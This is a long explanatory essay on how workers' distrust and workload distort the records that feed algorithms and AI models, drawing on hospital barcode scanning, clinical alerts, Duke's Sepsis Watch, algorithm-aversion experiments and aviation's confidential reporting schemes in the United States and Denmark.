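Their example is a film service that sorts viewers into those who like horror, those who like comedy, and those who like everything. One viewer mostly enjoys horror but also likes a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service puts her in the last group and fills half her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes. If she never clicks on a comedy, she gets almost only horror, which makes her happier and gets the service more clicks.

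Then the service considers showing fewer violent films. Its data shows that she never clicks on comedies, so the service expects to lose clicks. But under the new algorithm she might start clicking on the comedies she had always liked, and the service would gain clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that for some users, even a tiny change to an algorithm can make a forecast based on the old data about as wrong as possible. This is true even when the service can model the viewer's behaviour almost perfectly, because her behaviour changes with the algorithm. The proof shows that such errors are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur.

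Something similar could happen with the nurse who has no box for a confused patient and instead records that another patient needs help with eating. Her ward gets the nurse it needs as long as the form stays the same. Suppose the hospital then hires meal assistants and removes help with eating from the staffing score. Its records now suggest that the ward can manage with fewer nurses, but the confused patient is still trying to climb out of bed. The nurse will probably look for another box to tick, and the hospital has no data to predict which one.

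The nurse and the viewer may not be acting out of distrust, but Cen and colleagues do connect such behaviour to trust. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no reason to adjust their behaviour and guarantees them a minimum average benefit. With such an algorithm, the viewer would click on whatever she liked, and the service could use her data to plan changes.

### Has distrust ever broken a real model?

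A brief search found no deployed model whose failure anyone had traced to workers' distrust. The closest case is a system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a trial from May to July 2025 in which the system read 884 new notes and did worse than it had on older ones. The paper attributes the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. Clinicians could have changed how they write notes for many reasons, and the paper gives no evidence that distrust was one of them. The system ran silently, so they were not responding to its output.

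Better-known failures have other explanations. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside test of Epic's sepsis model at a large academic hospital, where the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients, raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and had a ranking score of 0.63. The paper does not attribute these results to distrust. In another case, COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients so much that one hospital stopped relying on its sepsis model. Vaid and colleagues report that the hospital withdrew the model, while ACP Internist reports that it switched off the alerts temporarily.

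Distrust may rarely distort records enough to make a model fail, but such a failure would also be hard to recognise. Investigators would need an independent count of what happened, evidence that trust fell before the records changed, and a way to rule out workload and new forms as causes. A developer who sees a model's performance fall can retrain it on newer records and may never ask why it fell.

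### Ways to check the records

There are several ways to look for missing or false entries, and each has blind spots.

| Method | What it can find on a ward | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Care that nurses recorded but did not give, and errors that they did not record | Shifts without an observer, and anything staff do differently while watched |
| Independent sensors | False readings and wrong times | Pain, confusion and anything else that no device measures |
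| Repeated labelling | Events that one person left out and another recorded | Events that everyone leaves out |
| Timing checks | Batches of entries typed at the end of a shift | False values entered at plausible times |

Direct observation is the most convincing method, and researchers have used it to compare doctors' notes with the examinations the doctors carried out. But it is expensive, so an employer can check only a small sample.

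*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a study of New York City, suggests that a small sample can still be valuable. It compares residents' complaints with city inspectors' ratings. The data covered more than 9.6 million complaints and a million ratings, according to *Scaling the Queue* (2026). Inspectors had rated only five of the 139 types of problem. For rats, complaints helped to predict what inspectors found, especially when there were few inspections. For the other four types, the correlation was at most 0.1, so complaints barely predicted the ratings. People in richer neighbourhoods also complained more. The study covers residents, not employees, and does not suggest that distrust kept poorer residents from complaining. But a hospital could likewise discover that its thousands of reports predict very little of what a few hundred inspections find.

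Sensors such as bedside monitors can check far more entries than observers can. Laboratory results also provide a check that does not depend on what someone types. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted probabilities for delirium and sepsis became less reliable over time. Those models used discharge diagnosis codes as labels, whereas a model for kidney injury used laboratory values. The researchers suggest laboratory labels may be steadier because coding policies change, but they did not test this. Laboratory labels still depend on someone ordering the test.

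Repeated labelling means having two people or processes record the same events independently. It lets a hospital estimate its total number of errors without finding every one. Suppose nurses on ward B report 100 errors, and an outside reviewer finds 50 by reading a sample of charts. If the nurses also reported 20 of those 50, they probably report about 40% of all errors, and the true total is about 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250.

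*Scaling the Queue* describes a method by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg that uses the speed of repeat reports to tell a street with no problems from one where nobody reports them. After a first complaint about a fallen tree, they look at how quickly others complain about the same tree. If a second complaint usually arrives within a day, few trees will lie unreported for long, but if it takes a month, many probably will. This would work less well on a hospital ward, because often only one nurse knows about an error.

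Once a hospital has estimated *m* and *f*, it can reverse the formula: true risk = (recorded risk − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*). For ward B, this is 2% ÷ 0.4, which correctly gives 5%. But if the hospital wrongly assumed that B missed only 30% of its errors, it would get 2.9%. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) makes a similar point, that reports of harm in general reveal the true rate in a group only if someone can estimate, or is willing to assume, how often its members report truly and falsely.

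Software that searches for mislabelled cases has not been a good substitute. Adam and colleagues tested three such methods on two datasets about income and credit. On the income data, all three found randomly scattered false labels better than chance. They had more trouble with false labels that came from a model's own mistakes, and on the credit data none found those better than chance. Such labels follow a pattern, which a program can easily mistake for a real pattern in the data. The missing errors on ward B would probably be hard to find for the same reason.

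Timing checks are easy to run because the software already stores the time of each entry. If a nurse enters eight patients' readings within four minutes at the end of a shift, she cannot have entered each one at the bedside. But she may have taken them all honestly and written them on paper first, and a colleague who invented a reading at the right moment would pass the check.

Developers can also test whether a model depends on recording habits. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* compares four versions of a model that predicts falls. The first uses all the data, including nurses' assessments, and the second omits the nursing data. The third replaces nurses' entries with markers of whether each field was filled in, and the fourth uses only these markers and patients' demographic details. If the third did nearly as well as the first, a change in charting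 habits could distort the scores, as it could with the model that infers nurses' worry from their charting. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, a study of heart attack patients, found that adding measures of nurses' documentation to a clinical model raised its ranking score from 0.71 to 0.76. Such comparisons measure how much a model depends on charting but cannot detect false entries.

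### When checking deepens distrust

Workers have more to fear from some of these checks than from others. An observer who reports totals for a whole ward poses little threat to a nurse, but a log of when she typed each reading gives her manager something to use against her. If managers reprimand nurses who enter readings in batches, the next month's recorded times will look better, but the nurses may have learned only to spread out their typing.

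Secret checks are riskier still. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that suspects its users of choosing their "likes" strategically, so it starts measuring how long they look at each post. Users find out and change how they scroll, the platform looks for another signal, and users trust it less after each round. Waiting before using the data doesn't help, because users in their model care about what eventually happens, not when. Their analysis is theoretical, but nurses who discovered that the hospital was secretly timing them would have good reason to wonder what else it was measuring.

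Asking clinicians directly may be safer. Adam and colleagues suggest recording what a clinician thinks just before and just after seeing a prediction, for a small random sample of patients. Asking only afterwards is unreliable, because the prediction may already have influenced the answer. Like interviews, this works only if clinicians trust the people asking.

Punishment can even ruin the check that uncovered the problem. Suppose the hospital works out that ward B has 250 errors and only 100 reports, and reprimands the nurses for the missing 150. The next year there are again 250 errors and 100 reports, but nurses who don't report an error now usually keep it out of the chart too. The outside reviewer reads the same number of charts and finds 25 errors instead of 50. Because nurses reported 20 of those 25, the hospital estimates that they report 80% of all errors and that the total is 125.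 It would wrongly conclude that the reprimand had halved errors and doubled the reporting rate.

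## Redesigning systems so that accurate entry is easier

A hospital that punishes staff for gaps in its records may only teach them to hide more of them. It can instead make accurate entry easier. After studying barcode checks, Koppel and colleagues advised hospitals to revise their protocols so that following policy is easier than departing from it, according to *Hospital processes are the usual causes for workarounds*, a summary by AHRQ, the American government's healthcare research agency. For example, a nurse giving an intravenous drug might have to choose between waking the patient to scan the wristband and breaking the rule.

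It is harder to establish whether such changes make records more accurate. Hospitals usually measure how often nurses scan or how satisfied nurses are with the software, and either figure can rise without the records becoming more accurate.

### Repairing barcode checks

*Uncoupling BCMA from its Unintended Consequences* (Kelly, 2009) describes how the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) investigated workarounds in bar-code medication administration (BCMA). Observers found that adding scanners to existing routines had left room for shortcuts. HCA took initial steps, but the problem persisted when it observed staff again. Some staff did not think their shortcut put patients at risk, and others believed their process was already correct.

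HCA then set up teams to investigate the five kinds of cause in Koppel and colleagues' study. For six weeks they surveyed and interviewed staff, analysed reports and inspected sites. The technology team linked relatively high numbers of workarounds to lost connections, faulty scanners and bad barcodes. The work covered 12 test hospitals and led to recommendations for the whole company, but Kelly does not list the recommendations or report how often nurses scanned before and after the work. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a hospital can find the causes of workarounds than that removing those causes reduces workarounds.

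Sometimes one awkward step accounts for nearly all the missing scans. Barakat and Franklin observed a British ward that used barcode scanning, where nurses scanned 95% of the doses that had a usable barcode. Eleven of the 12 doses they didn't scan were of a single drug, which they prepared in another room. Changing where they prepared it would probably prevent more missed scans than retraining the whole ward.

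*Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes an American unit that wanted every nurse to scan both the wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. In January, February and March 2024, 58%, 33% and 50% of nurses met that goal. From April, the unit used team meetings to explain the purpose of scanning, posted each nurse's rate publicly, and introduced smartphones that could scan barcodes and open patients' records. The share of nurses who met the goal was still about half in April and May, rose to between 67% and 68% over the summer, and reached 83% in September.

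The phones made bedside scanning easier, and the public list made skipping a scan more embarrassing. Thielges and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. The difference matters for the data because a nurse who only wants a better place on the list can scan a spare copy of the wristband, and the software will count it.

Some missing scans result from misunderstanding rather than lack of effort or fear. Drug Topics' *Improving Bar Code Medication Administration in Limited Stay Facilities* describes a group of cancer infusion centres that began to receive data on their own scanning. Their average scanning rate rose from 78% in January 2021 to 96% in December. Staff at one site had believed they needed to scan only the chemotherapy, not the medicines patients take before it.

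AHRQ PSNet summarises a project in which more than 40% of barcode alerts in a hospital's pharmacies occurred only because the software did not recognise the code, for instance when a package had several barcodes. The hospital addressed the most frequent problems through training, new workflows and software changes.

A presentation hosted by ANIA, the American Nursing Informatics Association, describes nurses who kept telling the pharmacy about medicines that would not scan. Their hospital replaced its manual reports with dashboards that let the pharmacy identify those medicines. By August 2023, scanning compliance in the children's intensive care unit was 95.5%. Nurses there had some reason to think their complaints led to repairs, though managers could use the same dashboards to see who was not scanning.

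*Sustained barcode medication administration rates less than 2 percent* describes a similar tool in a large health system in the American West. Pharmacy staff used it to find faulty barcodes, and managers used it to see how often each nurse overrode the scanner. Overrides fell below 2% and stayed there, a much lower rate than in the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied. Because managers followed up with individual nurses, some of the improvement may have come from pressure rather than better barcodes.

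*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* compares 1,490 doses that nurses were observed giving before a hospital introduced barcoded single-dose packets with 1,630 observed afterwards. The share of doses with an administration error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, although nurses were no more satisfied than before. With the new packets, nurses scanned the wristbands of only 13.6% of patients, up from 8.3%, and scanned 55.9% of the medicines, but they signed electronically for 96.6% of the doses. An analyst who treated each signature as proof that a nurse had scanned the right patient would therefore usually be wrong.

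Even a nurse who scans everything can create a false record. Kelly describes an analysis of error reports from 2000 to 2005 in which mislabelled barcodes were the most common cause of barcode-related errors. Some packets had another product's code and others had the wrong dose. Scanning such a packet raises the scan rate even though the resulting record is wrong.

The research supports barcode scanning in general more than it supports any particular fix. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021) conclude that scanning probably reduces errors in giving medicines. But much of the evidence comes from weak before-and-after studies with no comparison group, and most of the hospitals were introducing electronic medication records at the same time. Better labels may also do little to reduce workarounds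 on an understaffed ward. Van der Veen and colleagues found a link between workarounds and nurses' workload, but no link between workarounds and the share of medicines that had barcodes.

### Removing alerts that nobody needs

Hospitals can also improve their feedback data by asking for less of it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. It also cites a large health system where alerts interrupted staff 53,106 times and took up about 71 hours of their time each month. That is just under five seconds per alert, hardly enough time to read a warning, let alone check the chart and give an honest reason for overriding it.

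*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked its own clinicians to review its alerts. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of all the alerts they were shown and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. The hospital ran two rounds of the review programme, called Clickbusters, in 2020, with 24 participants.

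Each participant chose one or more alerts and worked through a ten-step procedure, which included reviewing cases where colleagues had rejected the alert, reading their override comments, and writing personally to the people who saw it most often. They then checked the medical evidence, discussed possible changes with the people responsible, and tested the new version. Each step earned points, with more for burdensome or complicated alerts. The winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card.

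They reviewed 84 alerts, switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Afterwards, alerts appeared about 71,000 fewer times a week, a reduction of roughly 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these. A primary care doctor with no certificate in building alerts had identified it.

The programme clearly reduced the number of alerts, but its effect on the data is unknown. Only 42,982 of the original weekly alerts had interrupted anyone, so at least 28,000 of those that disappeared had required no response. McCoy and colleagues do not report how often staff accepted alerts afterwards, or whether the reasons they gave for overriding alerts became more truthful.

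Even a higher acceptance rate would not have shown that people had begun to read the alerts. Staff originally accepted about 7,300 alerts a week, or 1.5%. If the hospital removed 71,000 weekly alerts that nobody ever accepted, the rate would rise to about 1.8% even if every clinician behaved exactly as before. An analyst would need to compare responses to the unchanged alerts before and after the removal.

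The evidence for teams that help clinicians use the software has a similar gap. EHRIntelligence reports that Rush, an American health system, set up a seven-person support team in 2017, and that clinicians' satisfaction with the EHR improved significantly. Satisfaction may have risen because the team fixed forms that had forced clinicians to enter nonsense. But it would also rise if the team taught them to fill in notes faster with stock text, which can describe examinations that never took place.

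Designers could remove some fields. At the New York hospital where clinicians entered "N/A" for patients' employment, registration clerks had already collected better answers. The hospital could have copied those into the medical record and stopped asking the clinicians.

None of these programmes tested whether people give more accurate feedback once they see someone act on it. A hospital could test this by telling a randomly chosen group of clinicians what happened to their corrections, then comparing the accuracy of their later corrections with that of the other clinicians. No such trial seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

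### Letting people change the answer

People sometimes falsify an input because they have no other way to change the output. The planner who understated her stock to get more pump seals might have reported it accurately if she could have changed the order directly.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its answers. In the first of three experiments, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model's predictions, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up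 to 10 points.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move the predictions.

| Largest change allowed | People who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.33 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.61 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.00 points |

People found a little control over the model almost as attractive as a lot, and having some control also seemed to improve their opinion of the model. In the third experiment, participants made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been free to adjust it.

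In these experiments, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and used it more. In the last round, those who chose to adjust it by up to 10 points were wrong by 17.9 points on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust it without limit did worse (20.3), and those who relied on their own judgement did worst (24.5). People picked their own method, so some of these gaps may come from differences between the people who picked each one.

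The experiments did not test whether people enter data honestly, because participants could not alter the facts about the students. Letting people change the output would plausibly give them less reason to falsify the inputs, but a small adjustment may not be enough at work. The planner wanted 40 seals when the software would have ordered 10. If it let her add only two, she would still have a reason to falsify the stock figure. Dietvorst and colleagues also point out that large adjustments can improve a forecast when people know something important that the algorithm does not.

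Limits on adjustments also create a problem for anyone who trains a model on the recorded adjustments. If a planner wants to add 30 seals but can add only two, the log shows a small disagreement. The software should let her enter the number she wanted, even if the company does not order that many.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina worked hard to make Sepsis Watch, an AI system that predicts sepsis in emergency patients, acceptable to its staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital introduced it in November 2018. Earlier alerts for patients getting worse had tired staff without improving outcomes, so the hospital kept the new warnings off the emergency doctors' screens. Nurses from the rapid response team, who deal with emergencies across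 the hospital, watched the predictions on a tablet, checked the patient's chart and phoned the doctor.

Those nurses helped design the application, and the hospital limited the number of warnings to what one nurse could handle. The tablet had a link to a two-minute survey for complaints and suggestions, and some responses led to visible changes within months. Nurses who had been passing messages about overdue treatment through a charge nurse began calling the patient's own nurse directly. The comment limit rose from 80 characters to 200, and nurses could comment on every patient instead of only when moving one between lists. This gave nurses who disagreed with a prediction more room to explain why. Sendak and colleagues estimate the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time.

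Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses liked the application and thought it was accurate, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor complained that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures, so the software seemed to be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. The calls also interrupted the doctors' work. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call if doctors had already treated the patient for sepsis or clearly ruled it out.

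Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the system, and they may have judged it more favorably than their colleagues did. Still, the nurses' continued use of it and the doctors' complaints suggest that staff felt able to say what they thought.

Neither study measured whether staff recorded anything more accurately. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped to build the system, says that Duke has doubled its compliance with a federal standard for treating sepsis within three hours, but this measures treatment rather than record-keeping. Before the launch, 50.9% of emergency patients with sepsis in Sendak and colleagues' paper received a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics on time. Doubling that would give more than 100%, so the institute must have used a different starting point. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the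 trial's registration, lists 32,003 patients in a single group, so the trial had no comparison group to rule out other causes of any improvement.

The system probably changed the data, though not necessarily its accuracy. Some doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they did not trust the warning. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who retrains the model will have to account for such feedback loops.

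Duke's team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in everything it told staff about Sepsis Watch, and described the system as a tool to support them. This may have prevented some needless alarm, and the training did cover how well the model performed. But an employer that avoids the term risks looking evasive later, especially now that many workers know to ask what an AI does with their data.

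### Matching the response to the complaint

Duke mostly answered complaints by changing the system, which Rivard and Lapointe (2012) call rectification. They compared 137 episodes of resistance to new software from 89 cases and sorted implementers' responses into four groups: inaction, acknowledging the resistance, rectification, and dissuasion, which means trying to talk or push people out of resisting. Cedars-Sinai chose a drastic form of rectification when it switched off its ordering software. The penalties that French coding technicians reportedly faced were a form of dissuasion.

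In Rivard and Lapointe's account, the effect of a response to user resistance depends on what it does to the causes of that resistance. On this view, a faster scanner should help nurses who object to a slow one, but there is no reason to expect it to reassure nurses who object to their manager. Rivard and Lapointe also note that resistance can be useful when it draws attention to a real fault. Organisations usually respond more than once, so a later simulation by Rivard, Moeini Aghkariz and Lapointe, *Exploring the Dynamics of IT Implementers’ Responses to User Resistance*, models nine typical patterns of response over time.

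Less resistance does not always mean better data, since threats can silence complaints without stopping false entries.

### When staff fear the record

When staff fear how managers will use what they record, whether easier entry helps depends on how strong the fear is. Suppose a nurse gives a dose an hour late and can either record the true time or sign for the scheduled time. She chooses whichever option has less counting against it. Her conscience and the risk of discovery count 5 units against the false signature. The effort of filling in the late-dose form counts 6 units against the true entry, until the hospital replaces it with a form that takes 1. She will then record the true time if her fear of how managers will use it adds less than 4 units.

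| Harm she expects from recording the delay | Cost of honesty with the old form | Cost of honesty with the new form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, so she signs falsely | 1, so she records the delay |
| 3 | 9, so she signs falsely | 4, so she records the delay |
| 6 | 12, so she signs falsely | 7, so she signs falsely |

The new form helps even a nurse who is somewhat afraid, but not one who expects 6 units of harm, because she would sign falsely even if an honest entry took no effort. A careless redesign can also make lying easier. If the new form fills in the scheduled time and asks for one click, the burden of a false signature might fall to 3 units, and the nurse who expects 3 units of harm would go back to signing falsely.

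The barcode projects are consistent with this view, but they are a weak test of it. Scanning a packet at the right bedside gives a manager almost nothing to use against a nurse, so better equipment can be enough. Scanning rose or overrides fell even in several projects where managers could see each nurse's figures. That does not refute the objection, because a nurse who fears her manager has good reason to produce more scans. She might still hide a late dose or a near miss, and none of the projects reported whether such entries became more accurate.

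Vanderbilt's reviewers were volunteers, and people who fear their employer are probably less likely to volunteer to criticise its software. If the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research distrusted anything, it was the model's accuracy. They had no employer to worry about and risked only a small bonus.

Sepsis Watch is a better test because some of the doctors were afraid. One nurse recalled that early calls drew questions such as "is this a lawsuit type of thing?" Doctors worried that if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis, the warning would count against them. One doctor imagined the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me". Sandhu and colleagues report that the two groups worked together better over time, and describe no new legal protection that could explain the improvement. Familiarity and polite phone calls may have been enough to reduce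 the fear.

However, the account of the doctors' fears about lawsuits came from the nurses, and a doctor can get used to the calls and still be careful about what goes in the chart. To find out whether this happened, Duke would have had to compare the reasons doctors recorded for not treating patients with what they told someone they trusted.

A hospital could test the objection with the form for late doses. It could give some wards the easier form, promise others that managers will not see individual delays, do both for a third group, and leave a fourth unchanged. Observers would compare a sample of recorded times with the times when nurses gave the drugs. If the easier form improved accuracy only on wards that also received the promise, fear was the main obstacle. If it worked just as well without the promise, the nurses had mostly needed a better form.

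## Protecting workers from the use of what they record

If a hospital promised nurses that managers would not see records of individual late doses, it would be following aviation's example. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also make mistakes that nobody else notices, and they can lose their licences or jobs by admitting them. The United States and Denmark restrict what the authorities can do with such admissions.

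### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to this crash. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2016). United quickly warned its own crews, as *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains, but nobody told the other airlines.

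The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about near misses but could punish the people who reported them. The FAA says it therefore asked NASA, which had no power to enforce aviation rules, to run a reporting scheme as an "honest broker". The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds, opened in April 1976. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" over the scheme's immunity. Legislation names NASA as the recipient of the reports, which presumably makes it harder for the FAA to move them to a body more willing to share them.

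Suppose a mechanic realises on Friday that he fitted the wrong bolt on Monday. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* invites maintenance staff, pilots, controllers and cabin crew to report such mistakes to NASA. NASA removes his name, his company's name and any other identifying information from the report (NASA, 2021). The FAA may not ask who he is, and NASA may not disclose it. If he files within ten days, the FAA gives him limited immunity from its own penalties. The immunity does not cover accidents, criminal offences or deliberate violations, and it does not stop an airline from penalising him if it learns of the mistake in some other way.

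Controllers have more to fear from the FAA than pilots do, because it employs most of them. In July 2007 *AeroSafety World* quoted the FAA's deputy administrator as saying that the agency had a very strong safety culture, and an official of the controllers' union as saying that its air traffic organisation "actually practices a blame and punishment culture". Controllers later got their own reporting programme. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, reports that it produced far more voluntary reports than controllers had filed before, and improved the content of NASA's database. Controllers had been free to report to NASA for more than thirty years by then, so an independent recipient had apparently not been enough.

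### Denmark before and after its law

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. In 1998 the number of reports fell to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen, who worked for the regulator. Distrust is a likely cause, since the fall came straight after the disclosure, but two yearly totals are not enough to rule out other causes.

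Danish air traffic controllers also kept quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) attributes their silence to fear of sanctions, particularly when the controller was partly to blame. The chairman of the controllers' association explained the problem on national television in 2000, and Parliament voted unanimously to change the law the next year.

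Under the new law, nobody may prosecute or discipline a person on the basis of a report filed within 72 hours. This protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It is an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give management a reporter's name only if there is evidence of declining competence, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs.

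Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. This 65-fold increase exaggerates the change in candour, because the 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, and only 40 to 50 of the 980 did. Reports of these losses, the one kind of event that controllers reported in both years, roughly tripled. Most of the other reports concerned matters that controllers had not reported before.

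Reporting rose less sharply in other parts of Danish aviation. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented at an international conference, gives an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in March 2007, so the increase lasted.

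The law protected people who reported and threatened to fine those who did not, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using the counts. The threat of a fine probably mattered most when someone else could reveal the event. Pilots and controllers both have to report, and a controller whose mistake appears in a pilot's report keeps the protection only by reporting it too. This gives investigators two accounts of some events, much like having two people label the same case. A controller who alone noticed a small error could ignore the threat of a fine with little risk, so reports of such errors are better evidence that protection worked.

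### More reports, and truer ones

A rise in reports can mislead an analyst. In autumn 2002 the Danish regulator ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not. Christensen's figures for private flying show 23 reported incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006. Pilots may just have become more likely to recognise and report incursions after the campaign, but a model trained on the first two years would estimate that the risk had more than doubled. Anyone who trains a model on such data should know the dates of campaigns and changes in the law.

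Even a complete set of reports can contain false accounts. Danish investigators check reports of losses of separation against radar and voice recordings, but they cannot check every small deviation that way. Christensen lists bias among the reporting scheme's potential weaknesses.

Workers who are afraid may still report incidents. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation for two years. Its 400 front-line operators at first reported incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder, a reprimand or extra training. Operators were quick to confess, because admitting a simple error closed the case before anyone asked harder questions. One told the researchers, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place". The line manager had assumed the wrong cause, and the operator found that version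 more convenient.

About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators. Operators then filed more reports, with more relevant detail, and investigators began to describe several causes where they had previously blamed one person's inattention. A model trained on the old reports to predict the causes of incidents would have learned to attribute almost every incident to the operator.

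This is better evidence about accuracy than any count of reports, but it comes from one organisation and mostly from interviews. Dekker and Laursen also worked closely with the new safety team, which may have inclined them to see an improvement. Confidentiality was only part of the change. Operators also now talked to colleagues who understood the work and could comment on the findings before publication. Operators said they reported more mainly because they could "make a difference", and they put this ahead of freedom from punishment.

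Exceptions to the protection can also lead workers to make false entries. Suppose controllers have 40 incidents in a year, of which 30 are slips and 10 are deliberate shortcuts. Before they get protection, they report ten of the slips and describe them correctly. Afterwards they report all 40, but call every shortcut a slip because they could lose their immunity by admitting intent. The number of reports has quadrupled, but the share with the right cause has fallen from 100% to 75%. The reports now provide better labels for a model that predicts when incidents happen, but worse labels for one that predicts why.

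### Safety, fraud and accountability

Employers have good reasons to want reports to name the people involved. A controller who keeps making the same mistake may be dangerous, a storeroom clerk may be stealing parts he records as issued for repairs, and a patient harmed by a wrong dose will want someone held responsible. Punishment may also make people more careful. GAIN Working Group E quotes this argument from the commentary on an American model criminal code, along with the reply that punishment cannot deter people from taking a risk they do not notice.

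The Danish scheme addresses the safety concern by separating correction from punishment. Naviair can retrain a controller, limit the positions they work in or even withdraw their certification, but not as a penalty. This distinction may not reassure controllers much, since losing a certificate hurts whatever the reason. But without it, Naviair would have to let a controller it knew to be unsafe keep working.

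Terms like these would still let a company act against fraud, because they protect what people report and not everything they do. The company could count its stock, find the missing parts and dismiss the clerk on that evidence. The American exclusion of criminal offences would also stop him from protecting himself by reporting the theft first. For accountability, the Danish regulator publishes analyses of the reports without names, so the public can see what is going wrong and what the regulator has done about it.

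Someone still has to decide which mistakes deserve punishment. GAIN Working Group E recommends the psychologist James Reason's substitution test, which asks whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless, and the employer should look at the training or equipment. The group also warns about "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident. The Australian nurses were describing this kind of rule when they said they expected to take the blame for shortcuts that their managers silently relied on.

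Hospitals could not copy the aviation terms unchanged. A controller usually knows at once whether two aircraft have collided, but a nurse who gives the wrong dose may not know for days whether it harmed the patient. If harm ended her protection, she would have to decide whether to report before she knew whether she would be protected. A hospital could avoid this by basing protection on what she did and knew at the time.

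Anonymizing reports also makes them less useful for training AI. Training a model to predict medication errors requires matching each error to the patient's age, drugs and test results, which is impossible once everything that could identify the event has been removed. An independent body could match the records before removing the names, but on a night shift with two nurses, the time of the dose might still identify the one who gave it.

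### Flight recorders, delivery vans and keyboards

Some kinds of monitoring do not require workers to type anything. Many airlines, for example, routinely analyse the digital data from ordinary flights through flight operational quality assurance programmes. American regulations bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Within the airline, a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can connect a flight's data to its crew and ask them what happened.

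The aircraft records its descent rate automatically, so the pilot cannot mistype it, and the protection should matter mainly for the pilot's explanation. The recorder might show a steep approach, but the pilot may be the only person who knows that a late instruction from air traffic control caused it. A frightened pilot could leave that out or invent an instruction that never came.

Some labour agreements apply a similar principle. Teamsters contracts with the parcel company UPS have barred it from dismissing drivers on GPS data alone, except for dishonesty. A manager who sees that a van was parked for forty minutes needs other evidence before dismissing the driver, who may have been helping at an accident. The exception gives drivers a reason not to lie about the stop, since they could lose their protection if they did. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling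 from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Staff there can negotiate over computer monitoring before it starts, whereas Meta's employees had to protest after the company announced its tracking.

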